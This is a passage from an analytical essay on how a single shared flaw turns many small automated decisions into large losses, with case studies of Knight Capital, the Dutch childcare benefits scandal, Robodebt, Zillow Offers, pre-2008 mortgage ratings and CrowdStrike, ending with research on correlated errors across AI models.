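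The SEC expected many brokers trading on their own account to satisfy most of the rule with their existing controls, and Knight concluded that it could do so too. Its compliance staff mostly listed those controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found this wording defective, although it accepted that the error was unintentional.

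### Why nothing stopped the orders

Most of Knight's controls against mistaken orders acted before an order reached SMARS, and it had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have exposed the fault, since each customer order led to almost 19,000 executions on average. One control limited the prices of child orders to within 9.5% of the best available price when SMARS received the parent, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the market opened, which included the 212.

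The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the position grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

The position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted almost immediately. A limit for the whole firm would have had to be much higher, but even a $500 million limit would have acted in under four minutes. By then, Knight would have lost about $35 million at the average rate, or less if losses were accelerating. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

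Knight relied on people to monitor SMARS through a program called PMON, which tracked positions only after trades had taken place. PMON didn't send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure or show the limits, so the people watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and some of its reports on 1 August were inaccurate.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened, so they knew early in the 45 minutes that something was wrong. But the account mixed trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the positions were coming from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

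The technicians wrongly suspected the new code, so they tried to fix the problem by removing it from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so flagged orders now activated it there too, and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Some of the failings clearly breached the rule, such as the lack of a firm-wide capital limit that could block orders, but others were less obviously breaches as brokers then understood it. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. It thought that the findings about retesting old code and having a second technician check updates resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed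 but not yet adopted.

### The smaller loss in October 2011

Knight had suffered a related failure in October 2011. It used test data one weekend to practice disaster recovery, and when trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. These changes made the same accident less likely to happen again. But the SEC found that Knight hadn't considered whether it could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever their cause. A general limit on orders might have contained both accidents, even though their causes, test data and a missing counter, had little in common.

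The 2011 loss would also have been a poor guide to how much the next failure could cost, since the loss in August 2012 was about 60 times larger.

### Which assumption failed

The averaging argument assumes that someone stops a fault before it affects many decisions. That didn't happen at Knight, where the fault continued for 45 minutes even though warning signs appeared early, staff were watching and noticed a problem almost at once, and the law required automatic controls. One case can't establish how often firms notice a problem early and still fail to stop it in time.

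The case is much weaker evidence about how often separate judgements go wrong together. Knight lost money because Power Peg kept following its instructions when the instruction to stop no longer worked, not because a statistical model misjudged 4 million different trades. The executions were repetitions of 212 orders, so an error correlation that counted them as 4 million decisions would be weak evidence about a model that assesses a different person or transaction each time.

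Even for the 212 orders, the correlation between errors would be hard to estimate. Before the attempted repair, flagged orders failed on the server with the old code and worked on the other seven. As with the common shock in the earlier example, the correlation would depend on how often such faults occur, and one incident isn't enough to estimate that.

The small size of each execution didn't keep its cost small, because the loss on one trade depended on how many others Knight was making in the same stock. This may not apply to other automated decisions. If a company's software pays a $50 refund by mistake, that refund costs $50 no matter how many other refunds the software pays by mistake.

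Knight's fault was also unusually easy to detect, at least in principle. The firm was trading far more shares than its customers had ordered, and comparing the two numbers would have revealed it. Software that wrongly rejects loans or benefit claims still produces one decision for each application, so the numbers match and someone has to examine individual cases to discover the errors.

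## What made the errors in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal add up?

The Dutch tax authority spent years demanding that tens of thousands of families repay childcare benefits, though they had done nothing wrong or had made only small mistakes. It treated many of them as fraudsters. This happened even though officials examined individual cases and parents could object to a decision and then go to court. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

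The law was read to mean that a family could lose its whole benefit for the year over a small fault. This reading was a wider cause of the harm than the software the authority used to score applications for risk. Official figures suggest that the software selected only a minority of the families who were harmed, though many accounts describe the case as the failure of an algorithm.

### How a small fault became a large debt

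The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study and use a registered childcare provider. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state refunded 33.3% of the cost for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and calculated the final amount afterwards, so even a parent who made no mistakes could end up owing money.

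Parents had to pay the rest of the bill. If they paid late or only in part, or if the childcare contract was missing a signature, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

Suppose a low-income family has an annual childcare bill of €10,000. The state pays €9,600, and the parents pay only €200 of the €400 they owe. A proportionate correction would treat their costs as €9,800, which would entitle them to €9,408, so they would repay €192. Under the all-or-nothing rule they repay €9,600, which is 50 times as much. This multiple equals the total bill divided by the unpaid part, so it is largest when the shortfall is smallest. A high-income family with the same bill and shortfall would also repay 50 times the proportionate amount, but its debt would be only about €3,330 because it received less.

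A large debt could then prevent parents from repaying in instalments, because the authority barred this for anyone it recorded as showing "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Once officials had labelled parents as fraudsters, the authority recorded this by default, without verifying it, if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. A €9,600 debt exceeds the €3,000 threshold, which a €192 debt would not reach.

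The parents' own mistakes may well have been independent, since one family's missing signature has little bearing on another's, but the families all faced the same penalty. Suppose 100,000 families claim the benefit, and each has a 5% chance of making the €200 mistake. About 5,000 will make it, with a standard deviation of only 69. The families should repay about €960,000 in total, but under the rule they repay about €48 million, a total that varies by only about 1.4% from year to year. An official checking the annual totals would see nothing unusual, because the flaw is present in every year's figures.

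The first conclusion of parliament's second inquiry was that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending legislation had laid the basis for much of the misery (Tweede Kamer, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024).

### How the risk model chose applications

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran what it called the risk classification model each month before it paid childcare and rent benefits. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones for the risk that they contained mistakes. Staff then checked by hand the applications with the highest scores.

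Developers built the model from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application on several dozen indicators, and the score rose the more the application resembled those classed as incorrect. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was how long ago the applicant's citizen service number had become active, which the authority used to estimate how long they had lived in the country.

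*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis from April 2022, compared the childcare applicants whom the model selected with all recipients of the benefit:

| Average for 2015–2019, unless stated | Selected applicants | All recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
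| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Median time since the citizen number became active | 2 years | 28 years |

These shares imply that the model was roughly six times as likely to select an applicant without Dutch nationality as one with it. That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, because the two groups probably also differed in income and other characteristics. The government's analysts argued that a selected person would probably still have been selected if one characteristic had been different, since the person's other characteristics also raised the score. But they based this on group averages and didn't rerun the model without the nationality indicator. They also acknowledged that they couldn't measure the effect of any single indicator, so an applicant near the cut-off might well have escaped a check if the model had ignored nationality.

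The Dutch government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and it has the stronger argument, since citizenship affected the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had already concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

The analysts partly explained the pattern in the table by noting that families with low incomes receive the largest benefits, so they have the most to repay if something is wrong. This also means that the model directed checks toward the families whom the all-or-nothing rule could hurt most.

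Any bias in the model was also shared across its decisions. If the model overestimated the risk of single parents, it did so for all single parents who applied that month.

### What the human check added

The authority automated only some of these decisions. Software alone approved applications with low scores, but an official decided on the ones the model selected. So at this stage, a person had reviewed the decisions that harmed families.

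That review was not an independent check on the model. According to Amnesty, which drew on the Data Protection Authority's investigation, officials received no information about why an application had scored highly and had to find out for themselves what might be wrong with it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, almost any defect could be enough to reclaim the whole benefit. The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

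The benefits agency, formerly part of the tax authority, later studied what happened to the applications the model had selected (*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 2024). There were almost 93,000, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of these cases.

The model's success rate of 60–70% is weak evidence that it was good at finding errors, because the officials who confirmed the errors applied the same strict rules that had produced the model's examples. Their decisions could also become new examples, since the authority kept adjusting the model as its examples of correct and incorrect applications changed. Regularly checking randomly chosen applications would have shown how often officials found errors in applications the model had not picked. The analysts recommended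 random samples and control groups in 2022, more than two years after the authority stopped using the model.

For its study, the agency also had staff compare 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other kinds of checks. Of the 600 childcare files from the model, officials had sent a letter asking for information in 448. In 221 of those cases they got no reply or an incomplete one, and they sent a reminder in only 71. The agency counted a missing reminder against the official, because it meant the official had reduced or stopped the benefit without giving the family a second chance to reply. In the comparison files, which came from families whom officials had checked because their benefits were large, officials sent reminders in only 14 of the 197 cases with no reply or an incomplete one.

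The agency found no indication that people selected by the model were treated more harshly. This finding is narrow because agency staff read the files, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. Nobody assessed whether the original decisions were right, and the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. But the childcare figures suggest that families could expect harsh treatment however they came to an official's attention.

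Amnesty and the agency disagree about how selection itself affected a family's income. Amnesty describes an immediate suspension of payments. The agency says new applicants had to wait for their money, while existing recipients kept getting the old amount until an official finished the review.

### Suspicion of whole groups

Officials also investigated families in groups. In CAF investigations, they looked for people who might be organising fraud for others, such as the owners of childminding agencies. Parents could then lose their benefit because officials suspected the agency they used. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, reported on 232 families in one such case and called their treatment disproportionately harsh.

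If one judgement about an agency decides the outcome for 232 families, the effective number of decisions is 1, even if the authority sends 232 separate letters.

The tax authority also used nationality to widen its searches. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led it to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Even if the alert was correct about 150 of them, it gave no specific reason to suspect the other 5,897.

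A screening team that assessed reports of abuse and was involved in starting CAF group investigations also received the model's risk scores. A high score could therefore have contributed to suspicion of a family even if the model never selected its application for review.

### How many of the victims the model selected

According to the benefits agency's study, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, or about 7%, were also recognised victims of the scandal. Officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025, according to the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). On these figures, the model selected about one in eight victims.

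The true share could be higher or lower. The agency published the 5,500 figure in January 2024, and the model may also have selected some of the parents recognised since then. But the 5,500 include people whom the model selected only for their rent benefit, which may have had nothing to do with their childcare case.

The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications in total. Even if each had come from a different victim, more than 17,000 victims, or about 40%, would never have had a childcare application selected. The official analyses of the model do not show how many victims whose applications it did not select came to the authority's attention through group investigations and how many through other checks.

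Amnesty's report did much to present the case as one about algorithms, but it called the model a "small but important" part of the scandal, a more limited claim than many retellings make. Parliament's first inquiry, which published the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), held the tax authority, the legislature and the courts responsible, and found that many parents never stood a chance. Two state secretaries summarised these findings for parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020).

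There is still a good case for taking the model seriously, because discrimination is a harm in itself, including for the 93% of selected people who are not recognised victims. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, by the Netherlands' human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), examined discrimination across the authority's working methods. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the institute found parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to come under suspicion of fraud.

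The model helps explain who was checked, while the all-or-nothing rule explains why a check could be ruinous. In December 2021, the government told parliament that people with high scores had a greater chance of a large correction because officials had applied the law too strictly. The rule would have harmed most of the recognised victims even if the model had not existed. Without the rule, the model would still have discriminated, but many of the families it selected would have owed hundreds of euros rather than thousands.

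### Why objections and appeals did not correct the error

Parents could object to the authority itself, then appeal to a district court, and finally go to the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes. Few did. The 93,000 or so applications that the model selected led to roughly 56,000 to 65,000 reductions or stops, but only 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. That is about one objection for every 16 adverse decisions and one appeal for every 180. (These figures cover rent benefit as well as childcare benefit.)

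Some of the parents who didn't object presumably had no grounds to. Others had little information on which to base an objection. Amnesty found that when parents asked what was wrong with their application or what evidence was missing, the authority often gave no answer. The low number of objections is therefore poor evidence that the decisions were right, although a manager looking only at the numbers might have read it that way.

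Parents who did go to court ran into the same rule. If an official, an objections officer and a judge each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a factual mistake, such as a payment the authority failed to record, only one mistake in eight would get past all three. But if the mistake is in the rule itself, and all three believe the law requires that rule, every case gets through, and adding more reviewers who share the belief would not help.

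The Council of State upheld the strict reading for years and changed its position only in October 2019. Courts follow earlier judgments so that similar cases end in similar ways. This is normally a virtue, but it also means that one reading of a rule can decide hundreds of appeals. Each judgment in the authority's favour gave officials another reason to think they were applying the law correctly.

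In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies that didn't have to apply the rule, among them the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal reached the wider public in 2018. The authority stopped running the model in November 2019. The immediate reason was that it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

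The compensation scheme provides some evidence that a different kind of check can find what an earlier one missed. Officials first do a quick test, then a full assessment in which they look at each year in more detail and hear the parent's account. By the end of 2025, the full assessment had identified about 14,740 victims whom the quick test had missed, roughly a third of the total. Officials had more time and information for the full assessment, and they could compare the file with the parent's account, which the authority's original reviewers often didn't have.

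### What the families lost and what the state paid

Repayment demands easily reached tens of thousands of euros, according to Amnesty. When Michiel van Nispen presented the report of the second parliamentary inquiry, which he chaired, he quoted Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who had received a demand for €125,000 (Van Nispen, 2024, *Speech Michiel van Nispen*).

Her case was extreme. The compensation includes 25% of the amount by which a family was disadvantaged, which would be more than €31,000 on €125,000. More than half of the recognised victims received no more than the €30,000 minimum after the full assessment, so their losses must have been smaller. These figures show that a typical demand was well below €125,000, but don't establish how much it was.

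Besides facing repayment demands, families fell into debt, lost their jobs or homes, became ill or broke up. Because they had to pay at once and in full, a sum that was small for the state could ruin a family financially.

The cost to the state is easier to add up. The Ministerie van Financiën gives these figures for 31 December 2025:

| Compensation scheme | |
| --- | --- |
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
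| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award per recognised parent | €40,418 |
| Share of recognised parents awarded €30,000 or less | 61% |
| Share awarded more than €90,000 | 4% |

Multiplying the average award by the number of recognised parents gives about €1.77 billion. The full bill is considerably higher because that figure excludes further damages, debt relief, payments to children and former partners, and the cost of running the scheme.

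These awards measure only roughly what families lost. The €30,000 minimum applies even if a parent lost much less, and some people who were wronged may have missed the deadline at the end of 2023. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 3 July, the state secretary accepted that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament.

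The official analyses of the model don't estimate how much fraud it prevented, so nobody can compare the system's benefits directly with its cost. To make up for the awards alone, the authority's strict approach would have had to prevent €1.77 billion of fraud that a proportionate approach would have missed. Whether it did is harder to judge because the model was designed to predict mistakes of any kind, not only fraud. The second parliamentary inquiry criticised the authority for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

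The Data Protection Authority also imposed two fines, which accounts of the scandal sometimes confuse. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of people suspected of fraud. Together the fines were less than 0.4% of the €1.77 billion, and neither compensated any family.

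While the errors were happening, the state's accounts would have shown almost none of this cost. When the tax authority wrongly reclaimed €9,600, the family lost the money, but the authority counted it as recovered, and it needed such recoveries to justify its detection work. Knight Capital, by contrast, lost its own money and knew within minutes that something was wrong. The Dutch state only began to bear the cost of its mistakes when it started compensating the families, years after its first demands.

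## How typical are these two cases?

The losses at Knight Capital and in the Dutch benefits system both came from a shared flaw, but the cases otherwise had little in common. Knight's flaw was a coding fault that ran for 45 minutes, while the Dutch flaw was a reading of the law that lasted for years. The shared causes of four other failures were a formula, a price forecast, an assumption behind credit ratings and a configuration file. All six cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so we can't tell from them alone how often a shared flaw leads to a large loss.

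### An averaging formula: Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients it might have overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a settlement for recipients, describes how it worked. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person didn't provide enough information to explain a difference, the government demanded repayment.

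The formula works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many welfare recipients don't. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job. In the second half she claims A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut her benefit by A$450 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

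People tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, so averaging their income usually overstates what they earned in the fortnights when they claimed. Most of the errors therefore make recipients appear to owe more than they do, so they don't cancel out across recipients.

The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$1,970 each. Some of these people may have been overpaid, so the totals don't measure the exact size of the errors. The class action also included about 202,000 people whose debts officials had calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar records, so the flaw didn't affect everyone who had a debt under the scheme.

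People noticed the problem long before the government stopped it. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, summarizes the later public inquiry. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government carried on despite legal advice that averaging was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. A tribunal decision could cancel one person's debt while the formula still applied to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials.

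TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. This often-quoted figure appears to include about A$1 billion of uncollected debts that the government cancelled. The government has paid or agreed to pay closer to A$1.4 billion: A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million under the 2021 settlement and up to about A$548 million, including costs, under a new settlement that the court approved in June 2026. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, which an average loss per person does not include.

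### A price forecast: Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought and resold homes. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said the business depended on accurately forecasting home prices three to six months ahead.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow then wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it hadn't yet bought. When it announced the closure on 2 November, it held about 9,800 homes and had 8,200 more under contract, according to RISMedia (2021).

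The write-down averaged about $31,000 per home bought in the quarter. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021), or about $400,000 each. On these figures the write-down was nearly 8% of the price, while the company's guardrail for its profit or loss per home was plus or minus 2 percentage points.

If forecasts for individual homes had typically missed by 10% in either direction, independently of one another, the errors would have largely cancelled, leaving an average error of only about 0.1% across 9,680 homes. The write-down overstates the actual average error because accounting rules let a company write homes down but not up, so it leaves out any homes Zillow expected to sell at a profit. But Zillow also expected to lose about $30,000 per home on the next batch, which is hard to explain by independent errors. Its chief executive,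 Rich Barton, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

Zillow's forecast may have been poor, or the housing market may have changed in a way no forecast would have caught. Comparing Zillow with other companies that bought homes in the same months would help show which explanation is right. Either way, the 9,680 purchases depended on one view of the market.

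The delay before resale made the loss larger. Zillow could check a forecast against a sale only months after buying the home. At the third quarter's pace of about 3,200 homes a month, Zillow would buy between 9,700 and 19,400 homes during a lag of three to six months. When it stopped, it owned or had agreed to buy about 18,000.

### An assumed correlation: mortgage securities before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks pooled home loans and sold senior and junior claims on each pool. The senior claims lost money only after losses had wiped out the junior ones. Rating agencies gave many senior claims their top rating, AAA, even when the loans in the pool were risky. Those ratings depended on how likely the agencies thought the loans were to default together.

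Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explained this with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. If the bonds always default together it fails 10% of the time, so pooling has made it no safer. For a default correlation ρ between these extremes, the chance that both default is

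p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

The table adds a pool of five such bonds, in which the senior claim fails only if all five default. The pool's column uses the beta-binomial model described earlier.

| Default correlation ρ | Two bonds: senior claim fails | Five bonds: senior claim fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.45% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 0.1 | 1.90% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 2.80% | 1 in 330 |
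| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

An analyst who assumes that defaults are independent when ρ is 0.1 underestimates the risk of the senior claim by almost half with two bonds, and by a factor of about 60 with five. Adding bonds makes the claim look much safer, but the accuracy of the rating then depends much more on the correlation estimate. The default records of individual bonds wouldn't show the mistake, because each bond still defaults 10% of the time.

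Coval and colleagues also simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years. They combined the middle-ranking claims from 40 pools into a new pool and divided that by priority too, a common practice with mortgage securities. With the correlation set at 0.20, the middle-ranking claim on the new pool earned an AAA rating. At 0.40, its rating fell to single-B, well below investment grade. Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% instead cut the rating from AAA to triple-B.

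The change in correlation was smaller than it looks. The paper's default probabilities fit the one-factor credit model only if 0.20 is the weight on the common factor (√r in the earlier notation). In that case r, the correlation between two borrowers' scores, rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

By mid-2007 the United States had 37,000 top-rated issues of this general kind. That year Moody's downgraded 31% of the claims it had rated on pools of asset-backed securities, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. An index of 20 triple-B mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

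The agencies' models shared more than one weakness. On a call in March 2007, Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed rising house prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. Moody's admitted in 2008 that a bug had led it to wrongly give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. All three big agencies also used versions of the same basic model in their rating software, so a second agency's opinion was a weaker check than it seemed.

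Correlation was only part of the problem. Coval and colleagues point out that more borrowers defaulted than expected and that lenders recovered less from those who did. They also discuss the rating agencies' incentives, since the companies issuing the securities paid for the ratings. The case is good evidence that a wrong estimate of correlation can make a dangerous pool look safe, but weaker evidence of how much that mistake contributed to the crisis.

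### A faulty file: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a small file that defined suspicious activity for the software to look for, and at 05:27 it withdrew the file, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the file sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, which means it reached an average of over 100,000 computers a minute during the 78 minutes it was available.

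CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of a new detection feature, which listed 21 input fields, and the software, which supplied only 20 values. The file of 19 July was the first to use the 21st field. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases and a stress test on the feature, and between March and April it released four sets of instructions that worked as expected. But the tests and the earlier releases all used a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the software never had to look for the missing one. More tests of this kind would not have found the problem. The last automatic check also expected 21 values and approved the file.

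CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, starting with its own computers, but it didn't do this for files of this kind. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. About 99% of the Windows systems were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes. The outage took television stations off air, disrupted air travel and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike gave no figure for what the outage cost its customers.

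### The six cases compared

| Case | Decisions or units | Typical loss per unit | Total | Shared cause | Time to detection | Who bore the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital | 4 million trades from 212 orders | $115 per trade | Over $460 million | Old code left on one server | 45 minutes | Knight and its shareholders |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognised parents | €40,418 average award | About €1.77 billion in awards | All-or-nothing reading of the law | Years, until October 2019 | Families, later taxpayers |
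| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | A$4,070 demanded | A$1.763 billion demanded, A$751 million collected | Income averaging | Over four years | Welfare recipients, later taxpayers |
| Zillow Offers | About 18,000 homes owned or under contract | About $30,000 | About $550 million | Price forecast | About three and a half months | Zillow's shareholders and staff |
| Mortgage securities | 37,000 top-rated US issues | Varied widely; about 93 cents on the dollar for one triple-B index | No single figure | Rating models and their assumptions | Years, until defaults rose in 2007 | Investors and banks |
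| CrowdStrike | Over 8 million computers | One crashed computer | No figure from CrowdStrike | Faulty file | 78 minutes | Customers and people who relied on them |

The totals aren't directly comparable. Knight's and Zillow's are business losses, the Dutch total is compensation, and the Robodebt total is money the government had no right to demand. Zillow's time to detection runs from the start of the quarter in which it overpaid to 17 October, when news broke that it had paused new offers.

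The two government schemes ran for years while the people they affected bore the losses. Knight and Zillow lost their own money and stopped sooner, Knight within minutes and Zillow within months. But CrowdStrike also stopped quickly, even though the immediate damage fell on its customers. This was probably because the crash of millions of computers was obvious. Six cases are too few to tell whether it matters more that the operator bears the loss or that the harm is visible.

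The cases also differ in how well they fit the averaging argument. Knight's trades and Robodebt's debts were small for the organisation involved, but a $400,000 home is not a small purchase, and human analysts helped rate mortgage securities. Together, the six cases support the broad claim that one shared cause can turn many separate losses into a very large one. Fewer of them are evidence about the narrower case of software that makes small decisions without review.

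### Why known disasters can't give a failure rate

Courts, journalists and regulators investigate systems that fail badly. They rarely write about a payment system that has worked for 15 years, or about a bug that an engineer found early. A list of disasters therefore doesn't show how many similar systems could have failed, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

Past disasters are evidence about the size of a shock, M in Nagaraj and Lee's model, but they reveal very little about its probability, q. If the six cases were the only failures of their kind among 100 comparable systems that had each run for ten years, the failure rate would be 0.6% per system per year. With 10,000 such systems, it would be 0.006%. For a company that could lose $460 million, the expected loss would be about $2.8 million a year at the higher rate and $28,000 at the lower one.

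The public also hears about large losses far more often than small ones. In the earlier example of a loss that doubles every 17 hours, half of faults cost less than €200 and only one in 10,000 costs more than €1 million. If newspapers reported only the losses above €1 million, readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that such faults are usually ruinous.

Some faults caught early are on record, often because something worse happened later. For example, the SEC described Knight's October 2011 loss in its order on the much larger loss of 2012. After its outage, CrowdStrike checked its other detection features and found none with the same mismatch, which suggests that this defect was unusual even within its own software.

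### What a long quiet record can establish

Card fraud is better evidence because card issuers have absorbed these losses for decades. It was also one of only two kinds of operational loss that US regulators could identify as predictable enough to budget for.

The other kind was the processing of securities trades, which is close to Knight's business. Knight's $7.5 million loss in October 2011 was about 1% of what its US share-dealing business brought in that year. Judged on that year alone, Knight would have looked like a good example of errors averaging out.

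A system can go many years without a disaster and still carry a substantial risk of one. If the chance of disaster is one in seven each year, the system still has about a 5% chance of going 20 years without one. Twenty years without a disaster are therefore not enough to rule out an average of one every seven years at the usual 95% standard. If 100 systems each went 20 years without a disaster, the same standard would rule out anything more frequent than about one disaster per system every 670 years.

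That stronger conclusion holds only if the 100 systems fail independently. If they all run the same supplier's software, their combined record may provide little more evidence than a single system's. On 18 July 2024, millions of computers were running CrowdStrike's new detection feature without trouble, as they had been for months. They had all avoided the crash because no file had yet used the 21st field.

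## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models tend to miss the same test questions, and they often choose the same wrong answers. This suggests that a company that uses models from several suppliers, to avoid having all its systems fail together, gets less protection than it seems to. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models, because some questions would mislead almost any model. Repeated runs of one model share even more mistakes, so asking it again removes little of its error.

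### Earlier work on shared mistakes

One way to make critical software safer is to have separate teams write programs for the same task and then take the majority result. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which such programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so programmers can make mistakes on the same inputs without copying one another.

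In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own human assessor, whose errors are independent of the other firm's. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second has to choose someone lower on the same list, without the benefit of a fresh assessment. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate than one human. Together, the two firms can then hire worse people than they would with human assessors, even if the algorithm never malfunctions.

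### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public collections of multiple-choice tests. One, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

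| | Helm | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Share of pairs that agreed more than at random | 97.5% | 100% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Sharing a provider added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added about 5 points, sharing a provider about 7 and sharing an underlying architecture about 8.

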